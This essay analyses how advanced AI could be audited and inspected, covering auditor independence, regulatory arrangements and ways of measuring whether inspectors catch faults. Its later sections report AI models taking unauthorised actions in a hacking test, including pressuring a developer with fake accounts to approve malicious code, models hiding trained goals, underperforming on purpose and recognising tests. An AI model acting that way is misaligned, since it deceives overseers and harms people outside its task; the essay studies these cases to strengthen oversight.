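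The Boeing case should worry AI regulators because the employees probably knew more about the aircraft than any outsider could, yet their expertise was little use when important facts didn't reach the people who had to decide. This happened at an agency with some 1,800 people on audit work, by Stein and colleagues' estimate. A regulator with far fewer people would find it harder to notice what a company's own checkers had left out.

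The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use, and deceived its certifier about it. European law required a government-approved private body to certify the company's quality controls, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. TÜV announced its visits, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. Surgeons noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines regulator found the silicone at the factory. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

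In 2017 the EU's highest court held that such certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the products, although they had to act if they saw signs of trouble. Newer EU rules on medical devices require certifiers to carry out an unannounced audit, including sample tests, at least once every five years.

An AI developer could fool an auditor in much the same way, by providing a copy of the model with safety filters that its customers don't get. An auditor can guard against this by also testing the model through ordinary customer accounts, without telling the developer which ones. A certifier could have done the equivalent by buying a PIP implant from a hospital and cutting it open.

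### The White House accord

Most of the new American arrangements for AI rely on outside auditors. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which signed through its AI business, xAI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the two-page accord. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them independently. A committee of independent board members should oversee everybody and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

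The layers resemble the way large companies organise financial audits, but no outside body has the role of the accounting board. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026 each must set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

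The order is odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company has to have standards to audit. An early start could help if the auditor comments on the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write them will later be judging its own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm on 31 December and not receive its first report until 2028.

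The company chooses the auditor, presumably pays it, and can replace it. No public body accredits the auditor or can punish a bad audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could both keep the promise even if one's auditor tested the controls thoroughly and the other's agreed to a narrow scope or assessed controls it had helped to design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, so stricter entry rules would probably benefit her business. But her list of missing rules is accurate, and accountants already work under most such rules.

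The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards. That may produce better standards than officials could write alone, since the companies know their systems best. But the companies under audit will also be writing the tests their auditors use. The accord allows for its measures to become law later, but until then there will be no outside check on weak standards.

### Illinois and California

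State governments have gone further than the White House because they can make binding rules. Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risks and to have an independent audit every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits cover the safety practices behind companies' most advanced models, according to Edinger's *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026).

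A yearly audit is a clear improvement on an open-ended promise, and a legal duty survives a change of management. But Gujarat's plants also had a legal duty to commission a yearly independent audit. How much the Illinois audits reveal will depend on whether the auditor fears the state more than losing the client. The state could make revealing audits more likely by sending its own experts to repeat some of the auditors' work each year. This would take only a handful of technical staff, because very few companies build such models.

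California has concentrated on the auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits that assess whether a company's internal controls, processes or systems comply with state law.

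| | White House accord | Illinois act | California's two laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Voluntary | Law | Law |
| Who may audit | Undefined "independent" auditor or evaluator | Independent third party | Verifiers designated under state criteria, and registered auditors |
| Key dates | Hire by 31 December 2026, no date for finishing | Signed 6 July 2026, audits every year | Register due by 1 January 2029 |

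California will have a register of auditors, which the accord lacks. If the agency can remove firms from it for bad work, a firm that is removed could lose its income from every client it audits in the state. In the example of the ten clients, that penalty makes honest auditing more profitable than false reporting, provided somebody finds the false reports. The register's main weakness is that the accord's auditors will have been at work for two years before California has to list any, and a lot of bad practice can become normal in that time.

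The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing. Fifty different state registers would inconvenience developers, but the federal government has set no standards for AI auditors that the states could copy. OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Large developers can afford audits more easily than small competitors can, so OpenAI's support partly serves its own interests.

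### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, has proposed the reform closest to the Gujarat trial. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, notes that safety claims about AI still rest on tests by the developers or by firms they select. It proposes that Congress create a federal clearinghouse to accredit audit firms, oversee them, and assign them to developers. AI companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system.

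If a developer can't replace its auditor, an honest report no longer costs the auditor any fees. In the earlier calculation, the auditor keeps all ten clients by reporting honestly, so even a small chance of discovery makes silence the worse choice. Paying auditors through a central fund also makes it harder for a developer to reward leniency.

The proposal's four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and assignment. The Gujarat evidence suggests adding surprise rechecks, with part of the auditors' pay depending on the results. If a recheck takes a tenth as long as an audit, rechecking one audit in five adds only 2% to the cost.

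The opt-in fee is harder to defend. A company that dislikes its assigned auditor could stop paying and leave, and auditors would know this. Companies with a lot to hide would also have little reason to join. Illinois could fix part of this by accepting only audits arranged through the clearinghouse, or federal agencies could refuse to buy models from developers outside it. The clearinghouse would then resemble Gujarat's reformed system, which plants could not opt out of.

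Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Suppose the clearinghouse accredited eight firms, and each developer had bought other services from five of them in recent years. Each developer would then have only three auditors without a conflict, and one of those might be busy. The clearinghouse would need to limit what else auditors sell to AI companies, as Congress did with accountants after Enron, and might have to train new firms before it could turn any away.

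Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors partly because Supreme Court rulings such as *Slaughter* have made federal agencies less independent. But a federal clearinghouse would have leaders too, and the president could presumably dismiss them. The same applies to the accounting board, because the Court ruled in 2010 that its members could not have two layers of protection from removal. Private auditors would provide some protection from political pressure, because a president would have to influence several firms instead of one office. The clearinghouse could add more protection by publishing its assignments and the reasons for any change.

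### An industry regulator on the brokers' model

Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis has backed another proposal, an industry-funded body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join and pay its fees. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine brokers or bar them from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises FINRA, approves its rules and hears appeals against its decisions.

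An AI body like this could pay specialists far more than the civil service can and hire them faster. It would give one group of inspectors steady work, as a shared unit does, but companies would fund it instead of taxpayers. It could also rewrite its tests every few months without waiting for legislation. Because it could expel members, its findings would have consequences that a hired auditor's don't.

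Critics of self-regulation worry that an industry-funded body would serve its members. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has thousands of members, so no single firm pays much of its budget or dominates its decisions. An AI body with five large members might get a fifth of its money from each. If one threatened to leave, the body would risk losing a fifth of its staff, and its directors would be tempted to compromise. Compulsory membership would remove the threat, but only Congress could require it nationwide.

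Large members could also write rules that suit themselves, such as requiring a $5 million audit that Google could easily afford but that might bankrupt a start-up. Writing about the accord, Desai similarly argues that what auditors expect of a developer should match the risk. One answer is to give large developers a minority of the board seats and the rest to independent experts and people from the industries that use AI.

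FINRA's record also shows why the public regulator behind it matters, and that this regulator can fail. FINRA and its predecessor repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage but missed one of the largest investment frauds in history, which he was running through another part of the same firm. The SEC had wider powers and received detailed warnings, but it missed the fraud too. An AI body that examined only released products could likewise miss what a developer's models did inside the company.

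No American agency could now fill the SEC's role for AI. CAISSI is too small and can't compel developers to cooperate. Without a strong public supervisor, a self-regulating body would be much like the accord, but with a larger staff. Congress could reasonably start with the supervisor and let it decide which jobs the industry body is fit to do.

### Company-paid auditors under the six tests

Private firms can probably offer more skill than most regulators, because they can pay for it and spread the cost over many clients. They still need both of the groups Desai describes: technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how attackers work, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls and evidence. A firm with only assurance skills might confirm that a developer has a procedure for stopping dangerous releases without noticing that the test behind it was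 too easy. Accountants are starting to combine the two. Their American professional body has launched a joint service that pairs a standard audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

Access is potentially the best feature of industry-paid audits, since a developer can show its own auditor anything, including material that a sector regulator has no legal right to see. But the developer can also show very little, so a useful audit report would list what the auditor asked for and didn't get. The banking supervisor could read that list before deciding whether the developer's audit helped in assessing the lending assistant. An audit under the accord would examine the developer's general controls and probably wouldn't cover the bank's product.

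Auditors' independence is the weakest point of this approach, and reputation alone won't fix it. METR's blunt review of Anthropic's risk report in October shows that an outside evaluator can criticise a company that gives it access, but a regulator can't assume that every commercial firm will do the same. The remedies with the best evidence are assigning auditors to companies, paying them centrally and rechecking a random sample of audits, and these work best together. If a regulator can manage only one, rechecks are the easiest to start, because they need no new law where it can already demand auditors' records. Britain's skilled-person reviews are a middle option, in which the firm pays but the regulator sets the question.

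Auditors paid by the developer can start quickly and fit their work around a release, which helps when a model changes every few weeks. Working to the developer's schedule also puts them under pressure, because a finding that delays a launch could cost the developer far more than the audit fee. The contract should let the auditor finish the report even after the launch and send it to the regulator without the developer's approval.

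Auditors that return every year can keep good records and recognise an old fault. Regular rotation would lose some of that knowledge but bring in an auditor with no past reports to defend. Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, so rotation alone looks like a weak safeguard. If a regulator requires it, the departing auditor should give the next one the test code and results.

An auditor has no legal authority to order a repair. Under the accord, the auditor reports its findings to a committee of the company's own board, whose members may be independent but still owe their duty to the company. A sector regulator can supply the missing authority if it has a right to the full report, a way to check it and the power to act on what it finds. For example, the banking supervisor could tell the bank to stop using the lending assistant until the developer fixed a fault the auditor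 had reported.

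## Dividing an inspection between sector regulators and shared specialists

Most sector regulators can order a company to repair a product but don't have enough people to find the fault in an AI system. Shared units and testing institutes often have the people but can't order repairs. Many inspections of advanced AI will need both, and somebody has to settle beforehand who does what. A hypothetical hospital case shows how the work could be divided and where it could get stuck.

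### A dosing assistant that misreads units

Suppose a company builds a dosing assistant on another developer's general-purpose model. The assistant reads a patient's notes and suggests a dose, which a doctor approves. It starts suggesting doses of a heart drug in milligrams instead of micrograms, a thousand times too much. Pharmacists catch two of these errors, but a nurse gives a third patient part of the dose before noticing.

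The hospital reports the incident to the medical-device regulator, which should open the case because it already oversees the product. *Article 74* of the EU's amended AI Act also gives the job by default to the authority that already regulates that type of product. Before any testing, the regulator should order the maker to switch off dose suggestions in every hospital that uses the assistant.

Some products have no obvious regulator. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the patients' watchdog Healthwatch England found mistakes in records written by AI note-taking tools. Twenty-seven such tools were in use, and none came under medical-device regulation. The British rules may change, since the government has accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare, according to Patient Safety Learning's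 *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). In the meantime, it would help if the body that receives the first report kept the case until another body accepted it in writing.

The regulator then needs to know whether the fault lies in the general model or in the maker's product. The incidents began soon after the developer updated the model, so the team takes 400 old notes that mention the drug, removes the patients' names, and runs them through the old and new versions, with and without the maker's software. Suppose it gets these results:

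| Notes with the wrong unit, out of 400 | Old version of the model | New version of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model on its own | 3 | 4 |
| Whole product | 2 | 31 |

The national testing institute, which may already have access to both versions, should test the model separately from the product. The shared unit should test the whole product, together with a specialist from the device regulator who chooses the notes and knows which doses are dangerous.

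In this example the institute would have correctly found nothing wrong with the new version of the model. The engineer from the shared unit discovers that the maker's software drops any unit containing the Greek letter µ before the model reads the notes. The old version asked the doctor which unit to use, but the new version guesses. Neither team could have worked this out from its own results.

The shared specialists sign the measurement of 31 wrong units in 400 notes, and the device regulator's doctors and pharmacists decide whether the risk is acceptable. The product got two notes in 400 wrong even with the old version. At that rate, 10,000 prescriptions of the drug a year would produce about 50 errors, and two or three would reach patients if pharmacists caught 95% of them. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many errors doctors make without the assistant and how badly each one would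 hurt a patient, and software testers have no special knowledge of either.

The device regulator also orders the remedy, and can keep dose suggestions switched off until the maker repairs its software and passes a test on new notes. Acting against the model's developer is harder, because a model that guesses at a missing unit may not break any rule for general-purpose models. If the developer also supplied poor technical documentation, the maker could report it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The hospital's own inspectors could ask why a doctor approved a dose a thousand times too high.

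### Getting information from two companies

Under Article 74, the device regulator can demand the maker's documentation and the data it used to train and test a high-risk system, including through remote access. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies and has already found other tests insufficient. In the dosing case the fault is in the maker's code, so the team would need the source code. It should keep a dated record of everything it tries first to show that those tests were insufficient.

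These powers don't cover the developer of the underlying model, so the device regulator would need to use the AI Office's 30-day procedure under Article 75. The regulator might ask whether the developer changed how the model handles missing information, and whether other customers had complained. The European Commission text lets the Office decide which information is relevant, so the regulator could ask for test logs and receive only a summary.

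Nobody has publicly reported using this procedure yet, and it won't help much with medical devices before August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that most medical devices containing AI will have to satisfy both the AI Act and the device rules, but the Commission has proposed a revision that would apply the AI Act to them only to a limited extent. Depending on the final text, device regulators could lose the procedure before they have used it. Legislators could prevent this by writing the same right to information into the device rules.

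When doctors type patients' details into a general chatbot, there is no separate device maker to question. If authorities have good reason to think the chatbot breaks the high-risk rules, Article 75 requires them to evaluate it together with the AI Office.

Where no law helps, a regulator could refuse to approve a dosing assistant unless the maker's contract with the developer guarantees notice of updates, access for inspectors and a copy of each old version for a year. Without the old version, the team in the example couldn't have shown that the update mattered. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large developer, but the developer would have reason to agree if every device regulator required them.

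### Passing results between bodies

The team in the dosing case holds confidential patients' notes, maker's code and developer's answers. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, authorities applying the AI Act must protect trade secrets, and before disclosing information that another authority gave them in confidence, they must consult that authority. They can still issue warnings and share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable agreements. These rules may not cover a bank supervisor worried about the same model under banking law.

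The team could avoid much of the difficulty by writing two documents. The first would be a one-page warning, sent to every regulator on the day the team finds the cause, that the new version tends to guess when a unit is missing. This would not reveal anyone's code. The banking supervisor could then check whether the lending assistant guesses when a payslip doesn't state whether the pay is weekly or monthly. The second would be a confidential file containing the logs, code and notes for the few people who need them.

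Whoever issues a warning also needs to know where to send it. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight EU member states had told the Commission about their single contact point for the AI Act, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

Article 78 requires authorities to delete the data they have collected as soon as they no longer need it, which makes it harder to recognise an old fault. The device regulator could keep its own test code and scores and delete the companies' data. It could also record at the start that the inspection includes checking the repair, so that it can lawfully keep the notes until it has done that check.

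The AI Act requires security clearance only for access to documents about certain systems that police, border and asylum authorities develop themselves, so the requirement wouldn't apply to the dosing case. But a testing institute may hold classified results about the model in that case. Since vetting can take months, each regulator should get at least one specialist cleared before a case arises.

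The tests also need somewhere to run. The hospital can't hand patients' notes to the developer without safeguards, and the developer won't let its model leave its own computers. Removing names from the notes and using an account whose inputs the developer can't read would be enough for most product tests. Invented notes would protect patients better, but they might lack the odd abbreviations and symbols that caused the fault. One set of locked-down computers at the shared unit could serve all the regulators for work on source code or weights.

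### One leader

One named person from the sector regulator should run the case from start to finish, because the regulator's lawyers will have to defend the decision if the maker appeals. This leader sets the timetable, keeps the list of what each company has handed over, and handles all negotiations with the companies. The leader should contribute to the performance appraisals of staff from the shared unit, to avoid the divided loyalties of the euro area's joint bank supervision teams, but shouldn't be able to edit the unit's measurements.

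The AI Act contains a good template for a mixed team. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and, if national authorities agree, borrow their investigators. The Office must share what they learn with the relevant authorities, and it can recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules. But these powers cover only products that the Office itself oversees. Medical devices stay with national authorities even when one company built both the model and the product. If a serious risk from a device affects at least two member states, authorities can propose a joint investigation, which the AI Office helps coordinate.

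### State and federal examiners at the same banks

If each sector regulator judges risk for itself, two regulators may judge similar faults differently. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2013; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues measured how much this happens among American bank examiners.

Banks with a state charter have both a state and a federal supervisor. After a 1994 law, the two began taking turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Both use the same rules and rate banks on the same scale from 1 (best) to 5. Because the turns followed a fixed schedule, a bank in trouble couldn't choose the more lenient examiner, and neither examiner systematically visited at worse times. Researchers could therefore compare the two supervisors' ratings of the same bank between 1996 and 2010.

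Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades. State examiners made 55% of the upgrades, partly undoing the federal downgrades. Moving from a state to a federal examiner worsened a bank's rating by about a third of a standard deviation, based on how much each bank's rating varied over time. The gap is small in points because ratings seldom change. On average, a first federal examination worsened the rating by about 0.07 points, and the state examination that followed reversed about 0.05 of that.

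The two kinds of examiner differed on all six parts of the rating, but most on the quality of the bank's management, where examiners have the most discretion. AI inspectors would probably show the same pattern. Two teams should agree that a product got 31 of 400 notes wrong, but could easily disagree about whether the maker's safety procedures are adequate.

Agarwal and colleagues think the state examiners were too lenient. Banks were more likely to get into serious trouble later if federal examiners had rated them much more harshly than state examiners had. An increase of one standard deviation in the gap between the ratings was associated with a 40% higher likelihood of serious trouble, though the researchers concede that they can't be sure the relationship is causal.

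State supervisors considered the study biased because two of its four authors worked at Federal Reserve banks when they circulated an early draft. Their association, CSBS (2012), sent the authors comments on that draft. The objection weakens the claim that federal examiners were right more than it weakens the evidence for the gap, which comes from official ratings and a timetable that the researchers didn't control.

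State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, apparently because they worried about jobs and lending. States that spent more on training examiners, or had more experienced ones, were closer to the federal standard. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that examiners were lenient in the hope of getting a job at a bank. A device regulator might similarly hesitate to withdraw the dosing assistant from hospitals that are short of pharmacists. The shared unit could train all ten regulators' specialists together, but it can't remove that pressure.

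Sector regulators and the shared unit should inspect together rather than take turns. For example, state and federal examiners both oversaw some banks continuously until they began alternating. Ratings then became more generous than at similar banks whose supervision hadn't changed. Inspecting together doesn't guarantee an agreed verdict, though, because in joint bank examinations one agency still leads and assigns the rating.

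A common method would remove some of the differences between regulators. They could agree on how many times to repeat each test, what to compare the results with, and a severity scale with worked examples. Once a year, specialists from all ten could separately rate the same five old cases and compare their answers. If the device regulator's specialists rate a fault "minor" and the aviation regulator's rate it "severe", they can discuss the disagreement before it affects a company under inspection.

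Joint sign-off is riskier, given the delays it caused at the AI and Digital Hub. A quicker version would leave the decision to the sector regulator alone. If the regulator accepted a risk rated severe on the common scale, it would have to give its reasons in writing, and a specialist from another regulator would have five days to comment but could not veto the decision. A lenient regulator would therefore have to justify itself to someone who is not under the same local pressure.

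### Two specialists in each regulator, nine groups in the unit

In the ten-regulator example, each regulator could supply the sector expert for its own inspections, and the shared unit could supply the other three team members. The unit would still have to cover up to nine inspections at once, so it would need 27 people. Each regulator would also keep two specialists of its own, which adds 20 people and brings the total to 47.

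| Arrangement | People in regulators | People in the shared unit | Total | Yearly cost at £125,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate teams | 80 | 0 | 80 | £10 million |
| Shared unit alone | 0 | 36 | 36 | £4.5 million |
| Mixed teams | 20 | 27 | 47 | about £5.9 million |

Only nine of the 36 people in the stand-alone unit are sector experts, so at least one of the ten industries would have none. The mixed arrangement has 20 sector experts, and the 11 additional people add about £1.4 million a year to the cost.

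Each regulator's two specialists would spend only a quarter of their time on inspections. They could spend the rest reading incident reports, deciding which products to inspect, and checking that companies have made their repairs. At least one of the two should be able to read test code, so that the regulator doesn't have to take the shared unit's results on trust.

Mixed teams are almost as reliable as separate ones and need 33 fewer people. At any moment, the chance that all ten regulators have enough of their own specialists and the shared unit has enough groups is about 85.5%, compared with 86.5% for separate teams. The most likely shortage is at a regulator with three inspections at once, where a colleague from its ordinary supervision staff could probably fill in.

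When all nine of the unit's groups are busy, the next inspection has to wait or go to outsiders. If it always goes to outsiders, they would handle 3.7% of inspections, or about three every four years at 20 inspections a year. This estimate uses Erlang's loss formula, a standard formula for busy telephone lines.

A tenth permanent group would cost £375,000 a year but take over only about two of these inspections every five years, which works out at nearly £1 million per inspection. Borrowing three people from a testing institute for three months would cost about £94,000 in salaries and overheads. A commissioned firm would charge more, but the permanent group would be cheaper only if the firm charged more than around ten times the cost of borrowing staff. The average British skilled-person review costs more than that, so the unit should agree prices with outside firms before it needs them.

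If all ten regulators ask for an inspection in the same week, outsiders probably can't cover the whole shortfall. The 20 specialists inside the regulators are most valuable then, because they can all start scoping the inspections and arranging access at once. Their regulators can also tell companies to switch off dangerous features while waiting for a group to become free.

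## Testing whether the inspectors can find a fault

The 47 people in the mixed arrangement could finish all 20 inspections every year and still miss most of the serious faults. Their staff numbers and output would look the same whether they caught the faults or missed them, and a team can issue more reports by inspecting less thoroughly. Counting the faults they find doesn't show how well they inspect, because a low count could mean that the products are safe or that the inspectors missed problems.

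The value of a clean report depends on how often the inspectors catch faults that are present. Suppose one lending assistant in ten has a serious fault, and a team examines one and finds nothing. If the team catches nine such faults in ten, the chance that this assistant has one falls from 10% to about 1%. If it catches only three in ten, the chance falls to about 7%, though the report could be identical. A high share of correct verdicts can also mislead, because a team that passed every assistant without examining any would be right nine times in ten.

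The regulator therefore needs to know the catch rate, and it can measure that directly only on systems whose faults it already knows.

### Planting a known fault

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office tested the checks behind Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products. Its investigators invented companies and applied for the label for products that didn't exist. Most of the products got it, including an alarm clock that supposedly ran on petrol. The test didn't measure how many real manufacturers were cheating, but the programme's checks clearly wouldn't have stopped them. The Environmental Protection Agency then made manufacturers send their products to accredited laboratories and get an independent body to certify the results. Those bodies also test a sample of products already on sale.

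A banking supervisor could do something similar with a copy of the lending assistant that serves no customers. Somebody outside the inspection team would build in ten faults. For example, the assistant might mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, or the bank's file might describe a newer version of the model than the one running. Only the head of the regulator, a lawyer and the person who built the faults would know about them. Some copies should contain no planted fault, because otherwise a team that objected to everything would get full marks.

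Ten planted faults are too few to measure a team's catch rate precisely. A team that finds seven could have a true catch rate from about 35% to 93%, and one that finds all ten could still miss a quarter of faults in the long run. The regulator would have to combine results over several years to get a more precise estimate. Planted faults also include only those that somebody has thought of. Real incidents, such as the dosing assistant's missing µ, make better test material than invented ones, as long as the details are changed enough that the inspectors don't recognise the case.

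### The same sample in several laboratories

Medical and environmental laboratories face a regular check called proficiency testing. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their measurements. A common score is

z = (x − X) ÷ σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers normal. A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction means that something has gone wrong. In the United States, laboratories that test patients' samples must take part for many common tests, typically with five samples three times a year, and get at least 80% of them right.

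Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests of their accuracy. In the 1980s the US Centers for Disease Control had methadone clinics send 13 laboratories prepared samples disguised as patients' urine. Many of the laboratories missed drugs in them, and the researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests. Inspectors would probably do the same, so a planted case should look like an ordinary one.

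Suppose five inspection teams each receive the same frozen copy of the lending assistant, in which changing the applicant's name alters an extra 5% of recommendations. With five hundred applications, the normal spread in the teams' results would be about 1.5 percentage points. A team that reports a difference of 0.2 points scores (0.2 − 5) ÷ 1.5 = −3.2, which warrants investigation. The team may have run each application only once, or chosen replacement names too similar to the originals.

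Two teams can agree on a measurement but disagree about what it means. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside a separate report by the institute. Both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Anthropic started after the institute had published its first account, so the comparison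 wasn't blind. In a blind comparison, neither team would see the other's conclusions until both had signed their own.

Each year, the ten regulators could send one planted case to two teams, which would take two person-years of work. They could also recheck four of the 20 finished inspections, which would take another 0.4 person-years if each recheck took a tenth of the original work. At £125,000 per person-year, the two checks would cost £300,000, or about 5% of the yearly cost of the mixed arrangement.

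### Hidden goals in AI models

Researchers have already planted faults in AI models to see whether auditors can find them. In an experiment that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, one group trained a model to pursue a goal and hide it. The goal was to exploit flaws in the scoring system that had rewarded the model during training. Four other teams, who were not told the goal, then searched the model for worrying behaviour. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, and did not find it.

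The fourth team's failure fits the idea that access matters, but the test covered only one model and four teams, so that team may just have been unlucky or less skilled. A regulator could separate the effect of access from luck and skill by giving the same team black-box access to some planted cases and white-box access to others.

White-box access doesn't guarantee success either. In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a similar game that tested ten methods of catching models that underperform on purpose. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from honest ones. Reading the models' outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Methods based on the models' internals did better at first but also gave misleading signals.

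Jordan Taylor, a researcher at the institute, holds the personal view that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is itself aware of it, for instance by using white-box techniques. He also thinks that today's models may make the job unusually easy, and that the biggest threat is models getting better at subverting oversight. *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how auditing may become harder. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that a team's score from 2025 still holds for the models of 2027.

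### Going back over finished work

Planted cases are artificial, so the regulator should also repeat a random sample of real inspections, as the engineering colleges did with auditors' readings in Gujarat. Whoever repeats an inspection shouldn't know the original verdict and should preferably use a different method.

Anthropic learned the value of a second search method this summer, after its first search missed an incident. An AI agent searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling records for METR and found a fourth incident among them. It then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts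 and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged.

The larger search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. The known incidents served much like planted faults, because a search that missed them would have been obviously inadequate. But with only four, a method that catches half of such incidents would still find them all about 6% of the time.

A careful second reader can find faults even without running new tests. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey used as evidence. It also thought the survey's sample was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion based on later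 evidence, including METR's own tests. An inspectorate that rechecked only final verdicts would have missed these faults.

### Whether the findings changed anything

Finding faults achieves little if nobody repairs them. Silicon Valley Bank still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings a few months before it failed. The regulator should record when it reported each serious fault, when the company claimed to have fixed it and when somebody retested it. It should retest the fix after the next model update, since a fault can return. Counting all repairs equally would reward inspectors for reporting trivial faults that companies can fix quickly.

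Inspectors should publish the same record of their own mistakes. After the Mythos 5 incident, the British institute paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a rethink of test design. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October the institute had made all three and could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, supported the work. An outside team could now try to break out of the new test environment, which would be better evidence of its security than a list of improvements.

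### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In October, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they had seen only Anthropic's internal version of the report. They began the work before Anthropic announced its deal to give a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

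The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they relied much less on the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their main reason would no longer hold for a more capable model, but the same methods might still lead to the conclusion that the risk was low.

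As reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who checked the published report line by line couldn't have discovered this.

Something similar happened with the company's estimate of how much AI was speeding up its research. Publicly, the company said the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Privately, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was technically accurate, but "about two" would have told readers more. With the private report and a good deal of other internal data, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but it added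 in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

METR's access has varied from one review to the next, so a change in its verdict could reflect a change in the company or in what METR saw. METR handles this well by opening each review with a statement of its access and of the company's rights over the text. Where Anthropic redacted something important, METR has said so and described what was missing as far as it could. A regulator could require the same statement from every inspector and read the redacted passages itself.

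### Models that recognise a test

An inspection also depends on the model behaving much as it would in ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

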